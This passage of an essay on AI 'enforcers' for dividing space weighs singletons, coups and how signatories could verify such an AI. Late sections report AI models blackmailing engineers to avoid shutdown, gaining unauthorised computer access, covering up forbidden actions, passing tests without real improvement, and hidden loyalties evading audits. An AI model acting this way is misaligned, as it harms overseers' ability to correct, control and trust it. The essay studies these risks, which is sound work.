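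If every probe from the solar system carries a genuine copy of the enforcer, and no copy lets a probe leave without one, then every later colony will have an enforcer from its first day, before anyone there has the industry to oppose it. The copy need not add much weight, since a few grams can store so much data. Someone would have to inspect each probe to confirm that the copy was genuine and in control.

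A single failure could leave a colony, and every colony descended from it, without an enforcer. Forethought therefore wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. With roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe, each copy's chance of ever failing would have to be far below one in 10²². Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software could achieve this. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has certain properties, so someone must first define those properties. It would be much easier to define "no probe leaves without a copy" than "nobody creates astronomical suffering".

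Rule changes would be another weak point. Forethought gives the example of everyone voting to add a prohibition, after which every copy changes its policy. To take part, a colony would need two signals, one to send its votes home and one to receive the result. For two signals, Olson's formula gives the share of the settled volume that could take part as 1/(1 + 2v)³, where v is the speed of settlement as a fraction of the speed of light. Most colonies could never take part in even one such vote, since the share is 12.5% if settlement spreads at half the speed of light and only 3.8% at 99% of it.

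Closer colonies could vote more often. A colony 6 million light-years away, just outside the Local Group, could exchange about 2,770 signals with home, enough for about 1,385 votes. At 11 million light-years, the limit would be about 755 votes. Even inside the Local Group, a vote that included Andromeda would take 5 million years.

Orders from the home galaxy could still reach many colonies whose replies could never get back, because an order sent soon after the probe has to make only one trip. Those colonists would have to obey rules they had no part in choosing. Eventually orders will stop arriving too, but Forethought expects that few warnings about new physical dangers will be needed, because scientists will probably have identified most of them before settlement begins. That reasoning doesn't apply to moral rules, because people's views might change long after the probes had left.

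### What the enforcer would have to watch

The amount of surveillance depends on what the enforcer has to prevent.

| Rule | What the enforcer would have to monitor |
|---|---|
| No unauthorised probes | Large industrial sites, launchers and self-copying machines |
| No rival to the enforcer | Also major computing centres and the training of powerful AI |
| No physics disasters | Any equipment that could cause one, and possibly the computers used to design it |
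| No hidden mass suffering | What computers everywhere are running |

Watching heavy industry might be enough to enforce a treaty that only divides territory. Forethought thinks the enforcer might need to monitor every large industrial facility in each star system, depending on the minimum equipment needed to build and launch a fast probe. Colonists could then keep their homes and conversations private.

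Physics disasters are harder to plan for, because nobody knows what would cause them. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that people could deliberately trigger vacuum decay with the most advanced technology. Stone asks whether this would take the energy of one star, a hundred stars or a whole galaxy. The enforcer could watch the largest energy users if it took that much, but would have to watch every laboratory if a small one could do it. Stone also worries about ideas so harmful and contagious that they could destroy a civilisation. To guard against those, the enforcer would have to monitor what people told one another.

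To find hidden suffering, the enforcer would have to inspect computers closely. If people can live as simulations, a data centre full of tortured minds might use the same power and give off the same heat as one full of happy minds. Forethought makes a similar point about trade between galaxies. From space, a computer running copies of a person would plausibly look much like one running simulated pleasure. The enforcer, or a delegate it trusted, would therefore have to audit the computations themselves. How many it had to audit would depend on how much suffering the rules allowed it to miss. It could find a planet-sized torture chamber by checking the largest data centres, but to protect every simulated person it would have to check every computer able to run one.

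Some rules would need greater certainty than others. Forethought would accept surveillance loose enough to let a few people avoid taxes, but wants extremely reliable monitoring for vacuum decay. It compares its proposal to Bostrom's "freedom tags", devices that would monitor each person, but hopes that watching large-scale industry will be enough.

Some of the intrusion might be avoidable. Stone quotes Jacob Watts's suggestion of a monitoring system that would instantly delete everything irrelevant to its task and alert others when it found a threat. A reader of Neyman's essay noted that people can wipe an AI inspector's memory after a search, but not a human's. Another reader replied that people would have little reason to believe the searches served only their stated purpose, and that whoever controlled them would be tempted to use them for something else. The system would also have to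 examine everything before deciding what to delete, so colonists would have to trust that nobody had secretly added to the list of things it was looking for.

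## Whether the power to enforce makes a world government

A treaty that divided space might create a world government without anyone calling it one. The argument has four steps:

1. To enforce the treaty against its strongest signatory, the enforcer must be stronger than that signatory.
2. To enforce the treaty for ever, the enforcer must stop every future rival from becoming strong enough to defeat it.
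3. An agency that can do both is supreme, because nobody can overrule it.
4. The enforcer is therefore what Bostrom calls a singleton.

The first premise is the easiest to doubt, because enforcers often rely on other people's strength.

### How strong an enforcer would have to be

Suppose three signatories, A, B and C, have strengths of 40, 35 and 25, and the enforcer has a strength of 10. Strength means whatever would decide a conflict, such as industry, weapons and computing power. The side with the larger total wins. If A breaks the treaty while B and C stay loyal, the enforcer's side has 70 against A's 40. If B or C broke the treaty alone, it would lose by a wider margin.

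The enforcer's 10 points don't change those results, since B and C could beat A without it. It helps by detecting the launch, convincing B and C that the evidence is genuine, and getting both to act at once, so that neither fears facing A alone. But if A and B agree to split C's share, they have 75 points, while the enforcer and C have 35. The other two pairs would also win. Any two signatories who agree therefore have more power over the treaty than the enforcer does.

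| Enforcer's strength | What it could do |
|---|---|
| 10 | Organise two loyal signatories against a lone violator |
| More than 40 | Defeat any lone violator without help |
| More than 50 | Defeat any two violators if the third signatory helps |
| More than 75 | Defeat any two violators without help |
| More than 100 | Defeat all three signatories together |

Only an enforcer with a strength above 100 needs nobody's help. One with a strength of 80 could impose the treaty on any two signatories, but all three together could still remove the enforcer. That would give physical backing to Neyman's rule that the major powers may retire the AI only by consensus. It would be hard to keep the enforcer's strength between 75 and 100 while everyone's strength was changing.

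The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a real example of a coordinating enforcer. When a member loses a dispute and refuses to comply, the WTO can authorise the injured member to retaliate, but it cannot seize anyone's goods itself. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear new cases. An enforcer in space that depended on its strongest signatory could fail in the same way. One reader of Neyman's essay imagines a coalition of world powers creating a "Guardian Council" of AIs and human overseers. The reader expects each power to be tempted to evade the council and seize a decisive lead, and doubts the arrangement would be stable for long.

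Adding up strengths ignores any advantage the defender has. Suppose an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. The enforcer would then need 120 to overrun A, but could survive an attack by all three signatories with anything above about 33. At a strength of 50, it could not conquer any of the signatories, even though they could not remove it. It might still be able to enforce the treaty, because wrecking a launcher is much easier than occupying a country. If the signatories had built locks into their launchers that only the enforcer could open, it might need even less force.

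The first premise is therefore true only of an enforcer that must act alone against a signatory able to resist it.

### Staying ahead of every rival

An enforcer that starts out supreme may later lose that position. If it has a strength of 150 and grows by 5% a year, while the signatories have 100 between them and grow by 7%, they will overtake it in about 21 years. To stay ahead, it would have to grow faster or hold them back. Bostrom expects that an agency with a decisive lead could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies that matter most for its security.

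An enforcer that stays ahead by growing faster could end up owning most of the economy, even if this approach sounds less oppressive. If strength depends only on industry, an enforcer stronger than everyone else combined must control more than half of all industry. Better weapons, greater intelligence or an advantage in defence could reduce that share. If the enforcer had none of these advantages, the signatories would have to accept it being richer than all of them combined.

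A coordinating enforcer doesn't have to outgrow the signatories, but it can't let any of them become stronger than all the others and the enforcer combined. In the example, A could defeat everyone else once its strength passed 70, if theirs stayed the same. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they started out equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. If A grew at the faster rate and everyone else, including the enforcer, at the slower one, A would be stronger than all of them combined in about two and a half years. To prevent this, Plan A would confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. Even an enforcer without much force of its own might therefore have to police how fast countries grow.

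The enforcer may not need to last for ever. Forethought suggests that its copies could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star system, ideally after the expansion of space had separated the galaxies. But Ord estimates that this separation will take about 150 billion years, so an enforcer that waited for it would have to outlast every rival anyone could build in that time.

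### When the enforcer is supreme

An enforcer that could defeat all the signatories together, and keep that advantage, would have the first of the two powers Bostrom gives a singleton, the ability to prevent any threat to its supremacy. The second is control over matters such as taxation and territory. Nobody could stop such an enforcer from collecting taxes, but its designers might have built it never to do so.

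Whether the AI would then have the second power depends on what counts as an ability. A bank guard with the only gun in the building is able to rob the bank, however honest the guard is. But if designers could prove that an AI would never act outside its rules, it would be odd to say that it was able to. If the signatories could amend those rules by consensus and the AI would obey, the highest decision-making agency would be the signatories acting together, with the AI as their army. Bostrom's concept covers this case, since the inhabitants of a singleton, or their elected representatives, may decide its goals. Either way, the world would have a singleton, and the AI might be all of it or only the armed part, depending on who controlled the AI.

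Help from home might take millions of years to reach a distant colony, so a copy of the enforcer there could not rely on coordination and would have to be stronger than all the colonists combined, even as the colony grew. It might organise some colonists against others for a while, but if they ever united against it, nobody could restore the treaty there.

Each isolated copy would therefore be a singleton within its own region, even if it rarely intervened. The signatories could have a weak enforcer in the solar system, which they could overrule, and still send out thousands of supreme enforcers on probes.

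### From protection agency to state

Neyman and Forethought both borrow the night watchman from a theory of the state. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick tries to show that a state could arise from anarchy without violating anyone's rights. His argument proceeds in four stages:

1. People without a government have rights and may enforce them. Because doing so alone is dangerous, they pay agencies to protect them.
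2. Agencies sometimes clash over their clients' disputes. If one usually wins, the loser's clients switch to it. If each wins near its own base, they divide the territory. If they are evenly matched, they agree on a common judge to avoid constant fighting. In all three cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system.
3. A few independents still enforce their own rights. The dominant agency forbids them to use unreliable methods against its clients. Anyone would be entitled to forbid this, but only the dominant agency is strong enough to make the ban stick, so it acquires a monopoly in practice.
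4. The agency owes the independents compensation for the ban. The cheapest way to pay is to protect them too, and an agency that protects everyone in its territory is a minimal state.

Nozick called this an "invisible-hand explanation", a phrase the Libertarianism.org entry *Nozick, Robert* traces to Adam Smith, because the state emerges although nobody designed it. People would design a treaty enforcer deliberately, but the third stage would still apply to anyone who hadn't signed. If the enforcer stopped only the signatories' launches, any other country could take the galaxies the signatories had reserved for each other, so the enforcer would have to restrain outsiders too. Nozick used the term "fundamental coercive power" for power that does not rest on the consent of the person subject to it. A supreme enforcer would have that power over every country that refused to sign and over everyone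 born later. By Nozick's reasoning, the signatories would owe them compensation, perhaps a protected share of space.

Nozick was answering people who thought even a minimal state was immoral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he took up the project after meeting Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted private agencies to replace the state entirely. In a 1977 reply, Rothbard argued that agencies could take their disputes to hundreds of different arbitrators without merging into a single system. He also objected that the dominant agency would use force against independents who had harmed nobody, merely because their methods might go wrong, and that compensating them would not make this just.

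Rothbard's first objection supports the distinction between coordinating and ruling. Two great powers would not form a state just by accepting an arbitrator's decisions. But the objection provides less support if the arbitrator can overpower both of them, because neither could then take its disputes elsewhere. His second objection would apply to any enforcer that stopped an outsider's harmless probe because it might break the rules later.

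Max Weber's 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* gave the best-known definition of a state, as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Other people may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber defined states by their reliance on force because he thought it impossible to define them by their aims, since they have pursued almost every aim imaginable.

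A coordinating enforcer does not meet Weber's definition of a state, because the signatories keep their own armies and decide when to use them. A supreme enforcer comes much closer. Neyman's AI would leave small crimes to national police, which Weber's definition permits because a state can let others use force. The definition also requires a human community, which the AI is not, though the signatories behind it would be. People who never agreed to the AI might not consider it legitimate. An enforcer with a monopoly on force but no legitimacy would resemble an occupying army more than a state.

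### Restraint without a ruler

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people can escape anarchy without submitting to a ruler. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he describes an order he calls "negarchy", in which the members restrain one another so that neither a member nor a central authority can dominate. One of his main examples is the United States from 1787 to 1861, when the states had their own militias and the federal government kept only a small army.

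That system worked much like the enforcer with a strength of 10. When farmers in western Pennsylvania rose against a whiskey tax in 1794, President Washington called up about 13,000 militiamen from four states, and the rebellion collapsed. In April 1861, after seven southern states had seceded, President Lincoln asked the remaining states for 75,000 men. Virginia, Arkansas, Tennessee and North Carolina seceded instead. Restoring the union took four years of war and left the federal government much stronger.

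Plan A contains a modern version of mutual restraint. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could most easily seize them. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its own machines rather than let the other take them, an arrangement the scenario calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* also proposes deterrence among several states. It extends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an earlier idea in which states refrain from seeking dominance because their rivals would sabotage the attempt.

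Deterrence of this kind needs something valuable that the other side can reach. A data centre in Mongolia and a launcher near Mercury are within reach, but a probe that has already left is not. A ruler who launched one could still lose cities and industry at home. That threat would deter anyone who valued them more than distant galaxies, but not a group that had left with the probe. Deudney himself, in *Dark Skies* (2020), opposes large-scale settlement of space, partly because he expects independent worlds to become dangerous enemies.

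Mutual restraint may also be temporary. Plan A points out that the START agreements on nuclear weapons broke down after about thirty years, and concludes that treaties can't last for ever. Signatories who relied on deterrence would avoid creating a ruler, but they would have to keep renewing their agreement for as long as anyone could still launch.

### Whether a narrow job is a form of rule

Supporters of a night watchman can reply that an agency with one narrow job doesn't govern, however strong it is. Neyman's AI would not run any country or decide how to allocate the universe. It would let countries later form a world government to settle matters such as whether to build a Dyson sphere, provided that nobody used coercion. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton must share the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as micromanaging and expanding their own powers.

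An enforcer that only stopped unauthorised launches might leave most people's lives much as they are today. But Neyman's proviso about coercion shows that even a narrow job can involve major political decisions. If most countries formed a world government and refused to trade with those that stayed out, the AI would have to decide whether this was coercion, and its answer would determine whether the new government could exist.

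Plan A tries to separate the power to keep order from the power to govern. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and stresses that he is giving his own opinion, describes a "sovereignty layer" and a "policy layer". Around 2040, once people were very certain that the AIs were fully aligned, they would give the AIs the sovereignty layer, the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Human governments would keep the policy layer, so the American president and the Chinese leader would still make day-to-day decisions. But if someone attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear attack for no reason, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse. A broadly favourable review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, notes that the scenario seems careful not to call the handover wise.

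The two layers are easy to tell apart when someone orders a senseless nuclear attack, but they overlap in many other cases. Alexander writes that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence would be safe, people should give them that long. Waiting would be a security decision, but it would also affect every country's medicine, economy and army for sixty years. A government that wanted to go faster would be in conflict with the agency that controlled its missiles.

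Turkey in the second half of the twentieth century is a human comparison. Elected governments ran the country, while the army regarded itself as the guardian of the secular republic. The army overthrew governments in 1960 and 1980 and forced others out in 1971 and 1997, the last time without taking power itself. Politicians had to consider what the generals would tolerate even when the army was not intervening. An AI might have less of this effect if its rules were precise and public, because politicians would know exactly what it would block, whereas vague rules would leave them guessing.

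### Who decides what the job includes

In a sermon before George I in 1717, Bishop Benjamin Hoadly argued that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is its true lawgiver, rather than the person who wrote it. Interpretation can greatly extend a limited power. The US Constitution allows Congress to regulate commerce among the states, and in 1942 the Supreme Court held that this covered wheat that an Ohio farmer, Roscoe Filburn, had grown to use on his own farm. The Court reasoned that if many farmers did the same, they would buy less wheat and so affect the national market.

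The remit of an AI that enforces the treaty would have to include stopping any rival that might defeat it. A chip factory, a private computer network or a university course in AI design could help to build such a rival. Each might be harmless alone, but the enforcer could conclude that together they were dangerous. It could then regulate all of them without changing its rules or wanting power for its own sake.

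People can disagree even about what keeping the peace requires. A reader of Neyman's essay asks what the AI would do if Beijing sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. The AI would have to treat Taiwan as separate from China to call this an invasion, and as part of China to call it policing. Doing nothing would favour whoever already had officers there.

Bans that sound simple raise similar problems. The AI Futures Project's supplement on space governance would forbid torture and slavery everywhere, but says an advanced superintelligence might need to reflect at length to find the "precise bounds" of such a ban. One difficulty it mentions is deciding exactly which experiences are negative. If the AI answered that question, it would also decide which kinds of minds people could create, and what they could do with those minds, on every inhabited world.

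Forethought accepts that its proposal depends on a guarantee that the enforcer would stick to its narrow code, and it would probably oppose the scheme without one. It thinks people will probably be able to build provably secure AI with a precisely specified remit. Such a guarantee is more plausible for a rule about launches than for a rule about suffering. Even an enforcer that obeyed its code perfectly could have a large influence on matters outside its remit.

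### The rule that applies when talks fail

Once an enforcer bans war, the default that applies when talks fail can determine who gets what, even if the enforcer never intervenes.

Suppose two powers, A and B, are negotiating over galaxies worth 100 points in total. A simple model of bargaining assumes that each side gets its fallback, meaning what it would have without a deal, plus half of what remains:

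A's share = A's fallback + (100 − A's fallback − B's fallback)/2.

In the table, A has the stronger army and faster probes, while B has four times as many people. The fallbacks are illustrative.

| What happens without a deal | Fallbacks (A, B) | Shares after a deal (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| The two powers go to war | 30, 10 | 60, 40 |
| All the galaxies stay closed | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| Each launches and keeps what it reaches first | 60, 20 | 70, 30 |
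| Each receives a share in proportion to its population | 20, 80 | 20, 80 |

A's share ranges from 20 to 70 depending on the rule that applies when talks fail. With more than two signatories, keeping the galaxies closed until everyone agrees would give each signatory a veto. If A, B and C from the earlier example would all get nothing without a deal, and they split the gains equally, each would get a third, although A was much stronger than C.

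Each power would compare the proposed default with what it could expect without an enforcer. If talks held under the threat of war had a one in five chance of ending in war, A could expect 54 points on average and B 34. Both would gain from an enforcer whose default led to a deal giving A between 54 and 66. None of the three peaceful defaults in the table leads to such a deal, so the powers would have to devise another. They would then lose one advantage of a night watchman, which was that it let them postpone the hardest questions about space.

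No list of rules could cover every resource that people might discover. When the rules didn't cover a case, the enforcer would have to either allow launches or block them until someone decided it, and either default would strengthen one side's position. The signatories would write the default, so they would be partly responsible for its effects.

Whether the enforcer recognised sales of claims would also affect who held economic power. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that the rich end up controlling most of space in Plan A's epilogue because owners can trade their claims for assets on Earth. The essay compares this to Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. An enforcer that upheld every sale would protect the resulting concentration of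 ownership, while one that refused to recognise sales would prevent it.

A supreme enforcer with a narrow remit would therefore influence the allocation of territory even if it never drew a boundary. It would still be very different from a general ruler, such as the immensely wise AI that Forethought mentions as an alternative, making all the important decisions in each star system. The table compares both of these and the weaker arrangements in terms of Bostrom's two powers.

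| Arrangement | Can it prevent every threat to its supremacy? | Can it control taxes and territory? | Is it a singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual deterrence | No. The powers can hurt one another, but none is supreme | No. Each power sets its own taxes and bargains over territory | No |
| Coordinating enforcer | No. A strong enough group of signatories can defeat it | Only while enough signatories support its decisions | No, unless the coalition behind it becomes permanent and unbeatable |
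| Supreme enforcer with a narrow remit | Yes | It enforces the division of territory and is strong enough to tax, though its rules may forbid this | Yes, either alone or together with whoever can change its rules |
| General ruler | Yes | Yes, as part of its ordinary work | Yes |

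## Who would control the enforcer

A supreme enforcer could answer to one party, to all the signatories together, or to nobody. If one party controlled it, the treaty would be little more than that party's promise to share. Joint control would protect each signatory from the others for as long as it lasted. If nobody controlled the enforcer, everyone would depend on the aims its makers had given it, including any given by mistake.

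### How one project could end up in charge

One party might gain control before anyone signs a treaty. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought describes how this could happen without a coup or even a plan. Whoever builds AGI first has to decide which rules to train it on and who settles the questions those rules leave open, and the obvious choice for that role is the project's own governing board. If the AI then helps to build better AI, the board could soon command a superintelligence that nobody else can match. Forethought thinks such a project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, and use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. The board could then design an enforcer for space that serves its own interests.

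Whether a project gets that far depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how well the project can manage without outsiders. Suppose a project starts six months before its rival, and each improves at the same pace once it starts. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is never more than about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every month for a year, the leader is 64 times as capable by the time the rival starts. The rival then needs another year to catch up, and the leader could use that year to stop the rival. If the monthly doubling stops after three months, the leader is never more than eight times as capable.

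Speed also limits how well others can respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's events happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a much riskier decision. A government that learned a rival was close to superintelligence might have to choose under similar time pressure whether to threaten it, attack it or make a deal with it.

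Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A government could still seize a company, but recent events cast some doubt on whether its monitoring would show when it needed to. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission without the company noticing. On 29 September 2026, AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment that leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

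No higher authority governs a national project, so other countries would have to check it themselves. They could threaten war, or withhold equipment for making chips, until the project shared its AI. In *How to make the future better*, William MacAskill points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan all control essential or nearly essential parts of the chip supply chain. Chip factories take years to build, which would give these countries substantial bargaining power early on. They would lose much of it once the project's machines could build the factories.

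### The case for a coalition of democracies

If the first AGI project might become a world government, Forethought would prefer that several democratic governments run it. It holds this view weakly and does not claim that such a project would be best all things considered. A company's AI would by default obey the chief executive or the company's governance structure, and a chief executive with a superintelligence might outwit, collude with or ignore the board. A single government could turn authoritarian, but if several governments shared control, the others could resist if one did.

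Forethought's reasons for leaving out most countries are more controversial. It doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy, and fears that pressing for one might lead the country to act alone. It also cites a 24-country survey in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

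It also compares how many people each arrangement would represent. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people adds eight orders of magnitude, and going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. The arrangements compare differently when measured by how many people they exclude.

| People represented | Orders of magnitude above one ruler | Share of humanity left out |
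|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Nearly everyone |
| 100 million | 8 | 99% |
| 800 million | 8.9 | 90% |
| 8 billion | 9.9 | None |

Orders of magnitude are a reasonable measure if the aim is a variety of moral views, since the second hundred million people probably add fewer new ones than the first. They are a poor measure of fairness, because someone in the excluded 90% has no vote however many others do. Forethought replies that most of the beings affected are not yet born and would have no vote under either arrangement. But nobody can ask the unborn for their consent, whereas a coalition could ask people in Nigeria or Indonesia and would be choosing not to. Görgen writes that governments of the Global South are already watching "from the sidelines" as Washington and the companies settle how to regulate AI.

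A coalition of democracies also fits badly with a treaty between the United States and China. If the coalition built the enforcer alone, China would have to divide space with the side that controlled enforcement. MacAskill suggests that China might still let the United States go first, in return for a credible promise to share power and respect Chinese sovereignty. He thinks the United States should be willing to promise this, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. But although China could punish a broken promise before the United States had superintelligence, it might not be able to afterwards, so it would want a share in controlling the enforcer before then.

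Countries left out of the coalition might also act first. Forethought warns that they could steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack. It proposes offering them major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty, but is reluctant to give authoritarian states formal power. The offer would matter more because a large coalition is hard to resist. If the coalition included every country that makes essential chip equipment, outsiders would lose their best means of making it keep its promises.

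### How a few people could take over

Even an enforcer built for many countries could end up serving a few people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three dangers, which *How to make the future better* summarises. AI systems could be loyal to an individual leader rather than to an institution. They could have loyalties that nobody can detect. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is unusually good at strategy, cyberwarfare or designing weapons.

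People who plan coups have usually needed soldiers, and soldiers can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If machines did the enforcing, only the AI that controlled them could refuse. Each danger could arise while people were building the enforcer, when it interpreted the treaty, and when someone supplied it with computers and industry.

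| Danger | Building the enforcer | Interpreting the treaty | Supplying its resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to a leader | Its rules make one president or chief executive the final authority | The leader can overrule the treaty's tribunal | The leader decides how much industry it may have |
| Hidden loyalty | Developers secretly train it to favour one signatory | Close cases tend to go that signatory's way | It underreports that signatory's growth |
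| Exclusive access | One signatory works with the full system while the others see a weaker version | Only that signatory can ask in advance how it would rule | That signatory borrows its factories or designs |

Bias in close cases would be especially hard to prove. Suppose a neutral enforcer would decide half of all close disputes in signatory A's favour, and a biased one would decide 60% that way. Under the biased enforcer, A would typically win 12 of the first 20 disputes, but a neutral enforcer would also give A at least 12 wins about a quarter of the time. The other signatories would need around 150 disputes to have a good chance of telling the bias from luck, and disputes over whole galaxies might not be that common.

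The proposed safeguards include requiring AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, testing it thoroughly, and having security strong enough to restrict even senior executives. MacAskill adds that several companies should supply military AI, several branches of government should oversee it, and developers should disclose enough for outsiders to notice a threat. For an enforcer, this would mean that no official of any signatory could give it private orders or alter it alone.

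These measures have limits. An AI that follows the law offers little protection from people who can change the law. Exclusive access is also difficult to avoid, because each signatory would need an AI adviser good enough to follow the enforcer's reasoning and spot a dishonest argument. An adviser that capable might be the kind of rival that the enforcer is meant to prevent. The signatories could allow such advisers but deny them control of factories and weapons. The advisers could then expose a biased ruling but not resist it.

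### What joint control would require

If every intervention needed all the signatories' approval, a violator could veto its own punishment. The signatories could therefore jointly control the enforcer's rules and the people who maintain it, but the enforcer would have to decide individual cases itself.

The signatories would also have to agree on how to allocate votes. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens. If two countries began with equal populations and one doubled its own, it would hold two thirds of their combined votes. Giving each country one vote would avoid this, but Forethought calculates that around 100 smaller countries would then each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. It prefers fixed votes weighted roughly by size, but admits that the weights could become very unfair as populations changed.

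Before they switched the enforcer on, the signatories would have to check four things:

1. Its written rules are the ones they agreed to, with no special role for any one of them.
2. Its training gave it those rules and nothing else.
3. It follows the rules in situations its developers did not prepare it for.
4. The copy in operation is the one they inspected.

The written rules are the easiest to check but the least informative. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) is the final authority on how the company wants its AI model, Claude, to behave, but the preface warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals.

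Training is much harder to check, because early stages can change the effect of later ones. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents discussing a "model spec", a written description of how an AI should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Models given identical examples could still adopt different values if the earlier documents discussed different specs. A signatory that inspected only the final stage might therefore approve an enforcer whose values someone else had shaped earlier. The signatory would have to examine every stage, including any work done by AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude already wrote more than 90% of its code in September. If AI wrote the enforcer's code too, the signatories would need to trust that AI, and perhaps the one that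 had helped to build it.

Testing can mislead if developers know the test in advance. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training on similar dilemmas improved the models' scores on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so the better scores made the remaining problems harder to find. Each signatory would therefore have good reason to write its own tests and keep them secret from the developers.

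Even secret tests can miss rare failures. If an AI breaks its rules in one situation out of 10,000, inspectors need about 30,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Forethought's scheme for probes requires each copy's chance of ever failing to be far below one in 10²², which would take more than 3 × 10²² tests to confirm. A hidden loyalty that affected only one rare situation, such as a coup in a particular country, might never show up in testing. To be confident that the AI had no such flaw, the signatories would need a mathematical proof or a way of reading its aims directly from its internal workings.

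Inspectors could check that nobody had swapped the enforcer for another version by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. But thorough inspection requires access to the whole system, and a signatory with a full copy could search it for weaknesses or use it to build a rival. The signatories might keep the only copies in jointly guarded buildings, where inspectors could study the system but take nothing away. Neyman's guess that great powers could reach about half the ideal level of trust seems reasonable for the rules and the running copy, but optimistic for the training.

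### When the AI itself holds the power

The signatories could lose control of the enforcer because its training failed. They could also give up control deliberately, as governments do in Plan A when they let AI have the final say over nuclear weapons. Or they could lose it gradually. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Signatories in that position might keep their right to change the enforcer's rules but rely on the enforcer to explain what each change would do.

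In all these cases, people would depend on what the AI valued. Kutasov and colleagues reported encouraging results in 2026. One of the models they studied misbehaved 22% of the time on tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations lowered this only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and more examples lowered it to about 1%.

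In another method, Kutasov and colleagues trained the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This worked about as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The conversations looked very different from the tests, so the improvement suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to pass them. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories of AIs behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

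The same team found that such training can have uneven results. The earlier model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. Yet in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas. An enforcer would constantly face unfamiliar situations, since no developer could train it on the politics of a civilisation that does not exist yet.

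More recent evidence is less reassuring. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on understanding what happens inside AI models, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also warned that such behaviour may become harder to catch, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

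Some of the failures suggest that giving an AI a narrow job may not make it safe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during cybersecurity tests. Testers had deliberately switched off some safeguards, and in three of the incidents a mistake in the test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic blamed its own security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An enforcer told only to stop launches could have the same faults. It might persuade itself that a harmless telescope was a launcher, or destroy a city's power supply to stop a launch.

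None of these systems is a superintelligence, and training methods could improve greatly before anyone builds one. But Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

### What a secure ruler gains from its subjects

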